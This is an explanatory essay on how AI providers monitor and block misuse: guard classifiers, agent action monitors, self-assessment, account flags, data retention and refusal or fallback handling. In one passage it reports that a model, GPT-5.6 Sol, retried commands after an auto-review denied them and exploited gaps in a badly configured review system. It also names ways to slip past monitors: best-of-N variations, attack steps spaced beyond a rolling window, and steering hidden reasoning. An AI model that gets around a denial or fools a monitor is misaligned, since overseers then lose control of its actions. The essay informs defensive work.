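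The operator can also use a model that reads a written policy. OpenAI has released an open one, gpt-oss-safeguard, and describes its own reasoning monitor as similar. A cooking website could write that its assistant may discuss food allergies but not doses of medicine, and change the rule the same day without any training. Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, describes companies' choice as a balance between the flexibility of a language model judge and the reliability and portability of other guardrails.

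Small guard models add little delay. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian each took under 0.2 seconds per turn in tests by Albrethsen and colleagues, so either could check a request while the main model starts. Policy-reading models can take much longer if they reason before answering.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Azure Prompt Shield missed most of the multi-turn attacks in the same tests. GPT-5.2, a far more capable model working from written instructions, missed many of the gradual attacks that Shen and colleagues gave it. Operators should test a guard on their own conversations before relying on it.

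If a guard rereads the whole conversation after every message, the total number of tokens it processes grows faster than the conversation. With 20 messages of 300 tokens each, it processes 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 63,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the conversation. Saving the earlier calculations avoids most of this repeated processing, if the guard's software allows it.

A provider can avoid most of this overhead by using a probe on the model's activations. An operator that rents a closed model can't do this because the provider doesn't share the activations.

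The provider can also read the model's hidden reasoning, check tokens before releasing them, and compare traffic from many operators. If a new attack hits 200 businesses in one morning, the provider can compare all 200 conversations, even though each business may notice only one odd conversation.

The operator has information that the provider lacks. When a security engineer asks for help testing a server, her employer, as the operator, can look up whether she has permission, whereas the provider has only her claim. The operator's software also has any earlier turns it dropped from the conversation to save space. The operator also knows where the reply will go, such as to a customer or straight into a program that runs it as code.

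OpenAI lets operators label requests with a safety identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole business. The label shows that two requests came from the same user, but not whether that user is, for example, a nurse.

### When the model can act

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which might search the web, read files or run commands. Each tool's output is added to the text the model reads. A user might ask an agent to tidy a folder, and at step 40 the agent might open a document containing a stranger's instructions to email the folder's contents elsewhere. A check on the original request can't catch these instructions because it runs before the agent opens the document. The service has to check tool results as they arrive, or the actions that follow from them.

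An action is harder to interrupt than a reply. If the monitor stops a reply halfway through a recipe, the half already shown may be useless, but an email takes effect as soon as the agent sends it. If deleting a folder takes a tenth of a second and the monitor needs three seconds to check the action, the folder is gone before the check finishes. Holding every action until it has been checked prevents this, but adds ten minutes to a task with 200 tool calls.

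OpenAI's auto-review can deny an agent's action. In OpenAI's tests at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 7.3% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command despite an instruction in the denial message not to. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never tried to get around a denial in these tests. A check on actions may therefore have to withstand attempts to bypass it by the model as well as by the user.

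The new monitor for Astra runs alongside the agent's work instead of holding each action. It reads the model's hidden reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and looks for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, such as by transferring private data without permission. The monitor is mainly a check on the model, not on a user attempting a jailbreak, though instructions planted in a document could presumably produce the same signs. The monitor can pause or end the task, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it does. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through the API stops.

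Coverage also depends on how a developer connects to the model. Some requests to OpenAI's Responses API carry no lasting identifier for the conversation. The monitor still checks these requests and can alert the operator, but it can't link them as parts of one task or pause that task automatically. If an agent takes fifty steps, the monitor may check each step separately and could miss a pattern that is obvious over the whole task.

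The monitor can't rely too heavily on the hidden reasoning either, because newer models have more control over what they write there. In one test, OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as in alternating capitals. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 16.1% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In tests of sabotage by GPT-6 Sol, monitors that could also read the model's actions did significantly better than those that read only its reasoning.

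Long tasks give a check more chances to catch an attack. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that needing a new jailbreak for each would quickly make it impractical. If a check had an independent 10% chance of catching each step, it would catch a 50-step attack 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). This calculation doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, because one method can get past the check at every step, so OpenAI concentrates on finding universal jailbreaks.

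False alarms add up in the same way. A check that stops a random 0.1% of harmless steps will interrupt about 18% of harmless 200-step tasks. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might interrupt legitimate long-running tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

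## Checks after the reply and across accounts

The checks described so far cover one conversation at a time, and most have to finish within a second or so. Providers also run slower checks after the reply has gone out. These come too late to block the reply, but they can compare conversations from different days and accounts, and they may lead to a warning, a suspension or a better classifier.

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the attacker starts a new conversation for each, a check on the successful conversation covers only one oddly worded request, while the account's history would also show the near-identical attempts that failed. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*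 cites this attack, along with state espionage and data extortion, as a reason to analyze requests together.

Large intrusions also spread over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A later session could therefore start with a working password and an ordinary request to log in.

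A slow check can wait for such evidence to build up, and it can use a larger model or a person. When Anthropic discovered that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million contractor exchanges, it searched the stored conversations with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. According to Constantin, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, the search covered only the human turns, so it could have missed harmful content that appeared only in the replies.

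People can't read millions of conversations, but they can look for patterns of use in summaries. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues had a model summarize each interaction and then summarize the summaries.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

Anthropic now has Claude write a short safety assessment of its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe the method, which the company has used since June 2026. It has three steps:

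1. Claude finishes its reply to the user.
2. The service adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation".
3. Claude answers with a compact assessment. It states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. One sentence explains what led to the assessment.

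This takes little extra compute because the model has already read the conversation and the service still has the calculations in memory, in the KV cache, so the model can continue from there. After a conversation of 20,000 tokens, the assessment might take 100 new ones, while a separate classifier would have to read all 20,000 at least once. The saving is smaller than the difference in token counts, because the 100 tokens come from a large model and a classifier can be much smaller. But running a second copy of a model like Fable 5 over every conversation would be very expensive.

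On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false positive rate was 1%, which is acceptable for a review queue but far too high for blocking.

The stronger classifier was itself a prompted language model, so the 78% measures agreement between two models, not the share of real misuse that self-assessment catches. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 80% of real misuse and never flags anything harmless. Self-assessment's true recall could then be as low as 62%, if it catches none of the misuse that the classifier misses, or as high as 82%, if it catches all of it. The false positive rate has a similar problem, because the comparison counts a correct flag as a mistake if the classifier missed that conversation.

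Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. One likely reason it finds misuse the others miss is that, unlike a trained classifier, it works without a list of harms written in advance. The one-sentence explanations should also make many accounts easier to compare.

The quality of the assessment depends on the model that had the conversation. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, since each better model will also make better assessments. The company's smaller models are presumably worse at it.

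### Whether a persuaded model will report the attack

If an attacker has talked a model into helping, the same model may judge that help acceptable when it reviews its own reply. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. O’Shei argues that small separate classifiers reason less well, but that the attacker's persona or story hasn't already influenced them. They are only partly independent, because an exchange classifier also reads the attacker's text, though it hasn't generated a long series of replies in character.

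Anthropic's overall figures don't resolve this objection, because they may include harmful requests that the model refused, which should be easy for it to report. If Claude had refused in 80% of the high-priority conversations and reported all of those, an overall reporting rate of 94% would mean that it reported only 70% of the ones where it helped. Answering the objection would require the reporting rate for successful jailbreaks alone.

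The large-scale misuse is better evidence that a model can report an attack it went along with. Few people would keep up a large operation if the model refused everything, so Claude had probably helped in some of those conversations and reported them anyway. This doesn't show how often a model does so.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* describes frontier models as lacking "metacognitive coherence", meaning that they often answer questions that they correctly classify as harmful when asked to judge them. This is a bad trait in a chatbot, but it means that self-assessment can catch some harmful requests that the model has answered.

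Whether self-assessment works probably depends on how the attacker persuaded the model. If the attacker used role-play, a plain question about safety may be enough to make the model drop the role. A false claim, such as the one in the Cisco Talos logs that a bulk mailing was going to former users of the site, is harder to correct. If the model still treats the claim as true when it assesses the conversation, it has little to report. An attacker who knows about self-assessment could also write text meant to influence it.

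For these reasons, self-assessment is a poor replacement for a separate classifier. Anthropic adds self-assessment to its existing layers, and O'Shei expects most companies to want an independent check as well.

### Extra checks on a whole account

Flags can change how a provider treats an account's later requests. If an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky in cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI can apply extra checks to every request from that account, whatever the subject. When OpenAI introduced this for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, it said the checks could apply across ChatGPT and Codex. Security work in Codex could therefore slow down replies to unrelated questions in ChatGPT.

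The extra checks are temporary, but they have no fixed end date because new risky requests extend them. Where the app offers it, a user who doesn't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't use these checks but is less capable.

A service has reason to be more suspicious of an account with several flags. For example, a classifier score might be 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a conversation with that score has about a 2% chance of being an attack. If one in 20 is an attack, as might be true of accounts with several earlier flags, the chance is about 51%.

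This reasoning overstates the danger if all the flags have the same innocent cause. The security engineer who tests her own server may trigger the classifier every working day because her job involves the same vocabulary. Her tenth flag is hardly better evidence of misuse than her first, but the repeated flags could keep her account under extra checks indefinitely.

Anthropic may similarly make its detection more sensitive for a time for users who repeatedly violate its policies, in effect lowering their threshold. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows it to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

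### Suspending one user or the whole business

An operator's account may carry traffic from thousands of people, so suspending it can cut off many who did nothing wrong. To prevent this, OpenAI lets operators attach safety identifiers to requests. An identifier only has to tell users apart, so it can be a code that doesn't include the user's name.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access if suspicious activity on API models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity passes certain thresholds. If the operator supplies user identifiers, OpenAI can revoke access for just the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the entire organization.

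A homework site with 40,000 pupils could therefore stop working because one pupil kept trying to write malware. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these limits, and an operator that needs access sooner has to contact support. Leaving out the identifiers saves very little effort and is a considerable risk, because a week without the model could ruin a small company whose product is a chatbot.

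The identifiers work only as well as the operator's sign-up system. If the pupil registers again with another email address, the new account gets a new identifier and a clean record. An operator that gives every session a new identifier would have the same problem with all its users.

Anthropic likewise advises operators to store an ID with each call and to consider assigning IDs to users, so they can find violations and act against the right person.

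### What zero data retention takes away

Checks across conversations need some record of earlier ones, but many businesses don't want the provider to have one. Law firms, hospitals and banks handle information that they may not be allowed to leave with another company. Providers offer some of them zero data retention, an agreement not to store their requests and replies. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

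A provider can still check a whole conversation under such an agreement, because the operator's software normally resends the earlier turns with each message. But the provider can't go back and review earlier conversations. OpenAI says its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

The provider can keep a record of flags without keeping the conversations. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, and OpenAI can still limit a user or organization that passes its thresholds. But without the text, nobody can reread the conversations to check whether the flags were right, or search them again with a better model.

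Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep a flagged chat or session for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. Keeping only flagged text doesn't help much against a task split into harmless-looking pieces, because no check flags the pieces.

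OpenAI partly makes up for the missing history by also blocking individual requests. If a request from an organization with zero data retention looks suspicious, the API may return an error, sometimes partway through a streamed reply. OpenAI applies these blocks on top of the account thresholds that other organizations face. Because it has no stored text to examine later, it has more reason to act immediately on a single doubtful request. A security firm that chose zero data retention to protect its clients may therefore have more of its legitimate work blocked.

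Anthropic initially chose to keep the data. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30 days' retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of that class, even for organizations that had zero data retention for everything else. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in some cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter.

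*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

### Keeping the history with the customer

Anthropic responded to the complaints with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta on November 23. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic there for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen credentials.

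When the system detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team collects the case from its storage or through an API and can then look up the conversations. Pogorelec writes that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud provider's staff can read the text. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, so the data never leaves its environment.

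This improves privacy, but a program that the provider wrote can still read every conversation. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before the beta, distinguishes the promise "Our employees can't see it" from the promise "our systems can't see it". A bank that objects to human readers may be satisfied with the first promise, but one that worries about hackers or court orders still has a month of sensitive conversations in storage that the older arrangement wouldn't have kept.

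The customer also pays for the storage and loses some features. For example, the API rejects new batch jobs, in which a developer submits many requests to be answered later.

Between the announcement and the launch, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it had argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is "not sufficient" against the most sophisticated misuse. By that argument, it accepted a gap of several weeks in its protection. The customers were established companies and probably posed little risk, but credentials stolen from one would have been especially useful to an attacker.

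An attacker can also evade a rolling window by spacing out the steps of an attack. If the window covers 30 days, as the retention rule does, steps taken five weeks apart never fall within it together.

OpenAI is developing its own version, Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026. The system scans data that the customer holds, or that OpenAI holds encrypted with keys its staff don't have. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

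### Who learns that an employee is misusing the model

The arrangements differ in who receives a flag and who can read the conversation behind it.

| Arrangement | Who receives the flag | Who can read the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's security team |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, as previewed | OpenAI, as a label for the type of activity | Not OpenAI's staff |

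If a bank employee uses Claude to plan a break-in at another company, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards flags the conversation to the bank. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the bank's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic can't read the transcripts, so it relies on the bank's account of what happened.

In most cases the bank is a better judge. It can find out whether the employee belongs to its own security testing team, or whether someone else was using her password. It also has a strong incentive to stop an intruder or a rogue employee. But it needs people to review flags promptly, because a flag that sits unread for weeks doesn't protect anyone. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue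 themselves.

The arrangement is weakest when the customer has a reason to overlook misuse. A company might play down an embarrassing case, and if its managers are behind the misuse, the flag goes to people who work for them. Anthropic still runs its blocking classifiers on each request and limits the program to organizations it considers eligible, which should keep out most front companies.

OpenAI's design would be better in that situation because the provider would learn that something was wrong even if the customer said nothing. But according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. A label such as "cyberattack" would be the same for a criminal and a company testing its own defenses, so OpenAI would still have to ask the customer which it was.

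## How a refusal is returned

When a check stops a live request, the service must respond to the user immediately, whereas a flag sent to the company's security team can wait until someone reads it. Providers respond in several ways, and some of these responses are hard to tell apart from an ordinary answer.

| Response | What the user gets | What the operator's software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal written by the model | A sentence or two declining to help | Ordinary text |
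| Partial answer | General information without the dangerous details | Ordinary text |
| Classifier block | No reply, or one that breaks off | A refusal marker from Anthropic, or in some cases an error from OpenAI |
| Fallback | An answer from another, usually less capable, model | The answer and a record of which model wrote it |
| Pause for further checks | A delay, then the answer or a notice | A slower response |
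| Loss of access | No replies from the affected models | At OpenAI, an error for every request |

### Answering part of the request

A model that must either answer in full or refuse has to guess what the user intends. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) argues that this works badly for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer can be safe but a detailed one could help someone do harm. OpenAI therefore introduced safe completions with GPT-5, released in August 2025. This method trains the model to be as helpful as it can without writing anything the safety policy forbids.

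After this training, a model could tell a novelist who asks about poisons what a doctor in 1890 would have noticed, without giving a working recipe. It would give a poisoner the same answer to the same question, so it doesn't have to determine which of them is asking.

OpenAI compared its GPT-5 reasoning model with o3, which it had trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer, particularly on requests whose answers could be used for good or harm, and much more helpful. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI saw the same pattern in controlled experiments. The improvement against jailbreaks is less clear. When OpenAI added a known jailbreak to requests about non-violent crime, the GPT-5 reasoning model avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for o3. The faster GPT-5 model did no better than the older GPT-4o (93.4% and 93.7%).

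A partial answer can mislead if it doesn't indicate what is missing. A nurse who asks about overdoses might assume a vague reply is everything the model knows. The operator's software can't warn her, because the reply is ordinary text.

### Anthropic's refusal marker

Every web response has a status code. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s usually mean something is wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. A classifier block at Anthropic returns a 200, so the software that receives it has to check a field in the response called `stop_reason`. For a block, this field contains "refusal" instead of "end_turn", the value for a finished answer.

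According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response normally also includes a category and a short explanation, for example that the request could enable cyber harm. The table lists the categories and the model that takes over when Anthropic's apps block a request to a Fable model.

| Category | What the request might involve | Model that takes over | Charged if blocked before any output |
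|---|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware or exploits | Opus 4.8 | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods | Opus 5 | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Building competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Copying out the model's internal reasoning | None | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other uses that Anthropic forbids | Not listed | No |

Some refusals fit none of these categories, and the category and explanation are then both null (empty). Anthropic doesn't plan to fill these gaps later, so software should test `stop_reason` and treat the category as extra information. The wording of the explanation can change, so developers can show it to users but shouldn't write code that searches it for particular phrases.

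In September 2025, Anthropic still returned the "refusal" marker without a message for the user, so developers had to write their own. Their software also had to remove or rewrite the refused turn before resuming the conversation, or the refusals would continue.

A block can arrive before the model has written anything or partway through the reply. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial reply unless another model takes over, because an incomplete answer can be worse than no answer. For example, a database script that breaks off early might delete the old table without creating the new one.

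### OpenAI's errors and notices

OpenAI reports a cybersecurity block in its API as an error with the code `cyber_policy`. The same code covers both the single-request blocks for customers with zero data retention and a temporary loss of access, so a developer can't distinguish them by the code alone. Sending a plainly harmless request on behalf of the same user should show which has happened, since that request should fail only if access is gone.

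A web server sends the status code before the text, so when the error occurs mid-stream, the service has already sent a success code. Software that checks only the status code will miss the error and may treat the reply as complete.

OpenAI's apps show users a notice instead of a code. While a further check runs, they may see "This request requires additional safety checks", sometimes with an offer to retry on a faster but less capable model. If OpenAI decides it can't safely show the reply, the notice becomes "This content can't be shown".

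Some versions still use an older notice, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". OpenAI stresses that a notice doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules, and the newer wording sounds less like an accusation, but it is also less informative. Users can tell from the older notice that the subject was cybersecurity and that earlier conversations played a part. With the newer one, they can't tell whether the cause was the current request or the account's recent history.

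When an allowed request is refused, OpenAI advises the user to try a narrower one, for example by leaving out exploit details that a defensive task doesn't need. The user then asks for less, whereas a jailbreak attempt disguises the same request. OpenAI adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed.

### How an operator's software gets it wrong

Some software treats every response with a status code of 200 as a finished answer, so an Anthropic block reaches the user as an empty message, or as a partial answer that the software saves as complete. The operator may not notice for weeks, because these blocks don't appear in error counts. In a batch job, Anthropic also labels refused items "succeeded". Anthropic suggests counting refusals and fallback answers separately, and raising an alarm when the gap between the two counts grows.

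The opposite mistake is to treat a refusal as a temporary fault. Many programs automatically resend a request after an error, because errors often come from overloaded servers. Resending a blocked request to the same model usually produces another block. At OpenAI, a program that retries a suspicious request five times may look like a person making six attempts, and the operator could lose access after enough of them.

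When the model writes a refusal itself, the response has no error code or marker. A shop that uses a model to translate its product descriptions could therefore publish "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" as the description of a kitchen knife. To catch these refusals, the operator has to check the text, perhaps with a small classifier.

### One request through fallback

Suppose the security engineer's employer has built a tool on Claude Fable 5.1. The tool streams its replies, and its developers have turned on fallback by setting the `fallbacks` field to "default". The engineer asks for help breaking into her own server.

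1. The API sends her request to Fable, and a classifier blocks it as `cyber` before Fable writes anything.
2. The API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, say Opus 4.8, and sends it the same request.
3. Opus has safeguards of its own. If they let the request through, Opus answers, and the engineer waits a little longer than usual because of the failed attempt.
4. The response names Opus as the model that answered. A marker at the start records that Fable declined, that Opus took over and that the category was `cyber`. A separate list gives the tokens for each attempt.

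The operator can instead name up to three fallback models, which is useful if it has tested its product with only certain models. The API tries the fallbacks in order and, if they all decline, returns the last one's refusal.

The engineer's next message goes straight to Opus. For about an hour, the API keeps a record of which model answered, and it skips Fable because the blocked request is still part of the conversation and would probably trigger another block. To keep this record, Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation (a short code calculated from the text) but not the text itself. The drawback is that the engineer may still get the weaker model for an unrelated question half an hour later.

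These later replies carry no handover marker, because no model declined anything. The software has to check the model's name or the list of attempts to find out which model answered. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so the API may try Fable again at any time.

The classifier may also fire after Fable has streamed part of an answer, say 200 tokens. The user keeps those tokens, and Opus continues from them in the same stream. Opus receives Fable's text but not its hidden reasoning or tool calls. The start of the stream lists Fable as the model, so software that reads the model name only there will attribute the whole answer to Fable. If the operator isn't streaming, the API leaves out Fable's partial answer and Opus answers from the beginning.

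Giving Opus the partial text is a little odd, since that text may have triggered the classifier. But the user has already received it, and Opus's own safeguards still apply to whatever comes next.

On the next turn, the operator's software must send back the handover marker in its original place. It must also remove Fable's hidden reasoning and any unfinished tool call that appear before the marker. An unfinished tool call isn't valid code, so a program that tries to read it may crash.

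If Opus is overloaded, or the operator has used up its allowance for that model, fallback fails and the API returns Fable's refusal with a suggested model to try directly. An operator may therefore see more refusals at busy times even though its users are asking the same questions.

The setting also applies only to the request that includes it, so if an agent hands work to other agents, each of their requests needs its own setting. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the agent that receives the refusal switches to the fallback model. One part of a large programming job could then come from a weaker model than the rest, which might help explain a bug in that part.

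In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the chat pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. OpenAI also lets the user choose, through a retry button.

### Why some requests have no fallback

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic blocks Fable's help with exploits because Fable is much better at them than Opus. An attacker who reaches Opus through a blocked request gains nothing, since anyone could have asked Opus directly. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic argued that for everyone else, an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

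This argument is less convincing for attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. Anthropic worries about these attempts because a rival could train its own model on the output, which is called distillation. At launch, Anthropic passed suspected distillation to Opus 4.8 like everything else. It now blocks attempts to extract a Fable model's reasoning instead of passing them on. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but a likely reason is that Opus's reasoning is also worth copying, so fallback would still give the rival useful training data.

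Developers can easily trigger this block by accident. Many prompts include instructions to write out the model's thinking in a scratchpad before answering, or to fill in a field called "reasoning". Such an instruction in the system prompt could cause requests from every user of the product to be blocked, and none of them would know why. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation of the answer instead, or reading the summary of the model's reasoning that the API can provide separately.

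### Charging for a refusal

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that a classifier blocked before any output. It now charges for such blocks in biology, competing AI development and reasoning extraction. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose these categories because they have few false positives. In every category, if a reply is blocked partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and whatever the model had already written.

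The charge probably does little to stop a single attacker. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, so 300 variations of a 1,000-token prompt would cost $3. A distillation campaign that sent a million such prompts would cost $10,000, which might make its organizers more selective. Even an unbilled refusal counts towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much it can send in a given period, which slows both kinds of attacker.

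Biologists with legitimate questions are also charged for blocks. At the same price, a block on a 100,000-token conversation could cost one of them $1, before the separate charge for the fallback answer. Anthropic warns that Fable's safeguards stop a large fraction of dual-use biology questions, and doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research. The low false positive rate must therefore depend partly on what counts as a mistake. If Anthropic counts a deliberate block on a drug designer as correct, the category can have few false positives even when many legitimate scientists are blocked and charged.

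Changing models would add another cost if Anthropic didn't refund it. Anthropic charges much less for text whose calculations it has already cached, but Opus can't use Fable's calculations and has to process the whole conversation itself. At the launch prices that Bricken and colleagues give, storing text in the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price. Without a refund, processing the earlier conversation would cost at least 12.5 times as much as reading it from the cache.

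The refund is automatic for operators who use Anthropic's built-in fallback. Operators who write their own retry have to claim it, and there is no refund on Claude Haiku 5.5.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it promised in its announcement to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation went to Opus instead. Anthropic didn't mention another safeguard there, but described it on page 13 of the 319-page system card. This safeguard applied to people building cutting-edge language models and was designed to be hidden from them.

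According to the original passage, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would not fall back to another model. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adding a steering vector (a list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or using a small set of specially trained parameters.

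Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company acted because it feared speeding up rivals who might build equally risky systems without equally strong protections. Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about the people most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that open-source researchers, AI safety experts and former employees objected to them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the practice "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that critics also feared the restrictions,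 and especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research.

Anthropic backed down from the policy within about two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statement that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. Anthropic called the earlier, hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

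The June 11 changelog in the revised system card confirms the change, describing a safeguard that now triggers fallback to an Opus model. In a later passage, Anthropic acknowledges that the initial version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning that the company altered the model's abilities while it was answering. Early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, but Anthropic's published account doesn't measure how much worse the answers became in the version it launched.

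Anthropic defended its first choice, an invisible safeguard, by writing that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". An attacker who sees each block can keep changing the request until it gets through, so the provider has to block a wide margin of similar requests as well. If the attacker can't tell that a safeguard has acted, a narrower one may be enough, and fewer harmless requests trigger it. Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible version.

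Secrecy probably wouldn't have worked for long against serious rivals. Someone building a training system can measure whether the code runs faster and compare Fable's suggestions with another model's. Anthropic had also disclosed that the safeguard existed, so a rival would know to look for it. The secrecy was most likely to fool ordinary programmers who had no reason to check.

The harm to that programmer could be considerable. Even if only three answers in 10,000 were affected, anyone who got a poor answer about training a model would have to wonder whether it was one of them, and might spend a day looking for their own mistake. A researcher comparing Fable with other models could publish a score that partly measured the sabotage. If the block were visible, both would know to use a different model, and they could complain.

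The extra false positives therefore seem worth accepting. But making the safeguard visible doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic shouldn't restrict this work at all. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category entirely. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the research it wanted to deny to others.

### How much to explain

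A provider can tell users that it blocked a request without telling them exactly why. The block itself is useful to an attacker because it shows that an attempt failed. Naming the category adds little, since someone who asks for malware knows what the request was about. Revealing the classifier's score or the exact sentence that triggered the block would help the attacker much more. With the score, the attacker could see whether each change brought the request closer to the threshold.

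Knowing the category can greatly help honest users find what caused a refusal. A developer who sees `reasoning_extraction` can check the system prompt for a scratchpad instruction, while one who sees only "refusal" might spend hours on the wrong problem. Anthropic names the policy area but doesn't reveal the score or the sentence that triggered the refusal, which seems a reasonable compromise. Some users are still stuck, such as a toxicologist who has uploaded a 60-page file and doesn't know which page caused the refusal.

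Human support can fill part of the gap. OpenAI asks people who are repeatedly blocked by mistake to send the exact notice, the time, a brief description of the task and, if they have it, the request ID. Staff can then investigate the individual case without publicly explaining how the classifier works, but this takes far longer than reading an error message.

Even an unexplained refusal can reveal something about the material the user submitted. Suppose a programmer asks a model to review a large program one function at a time, and the model helps with most functions but refuses to work on one. The refusal suggests that this function may contain an exploitable flaw. The security company CrowdStrike calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery" in *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* and points out that defenders can interpret such signals and act on them. An attacker with a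 copy of the code could presumably do the same.

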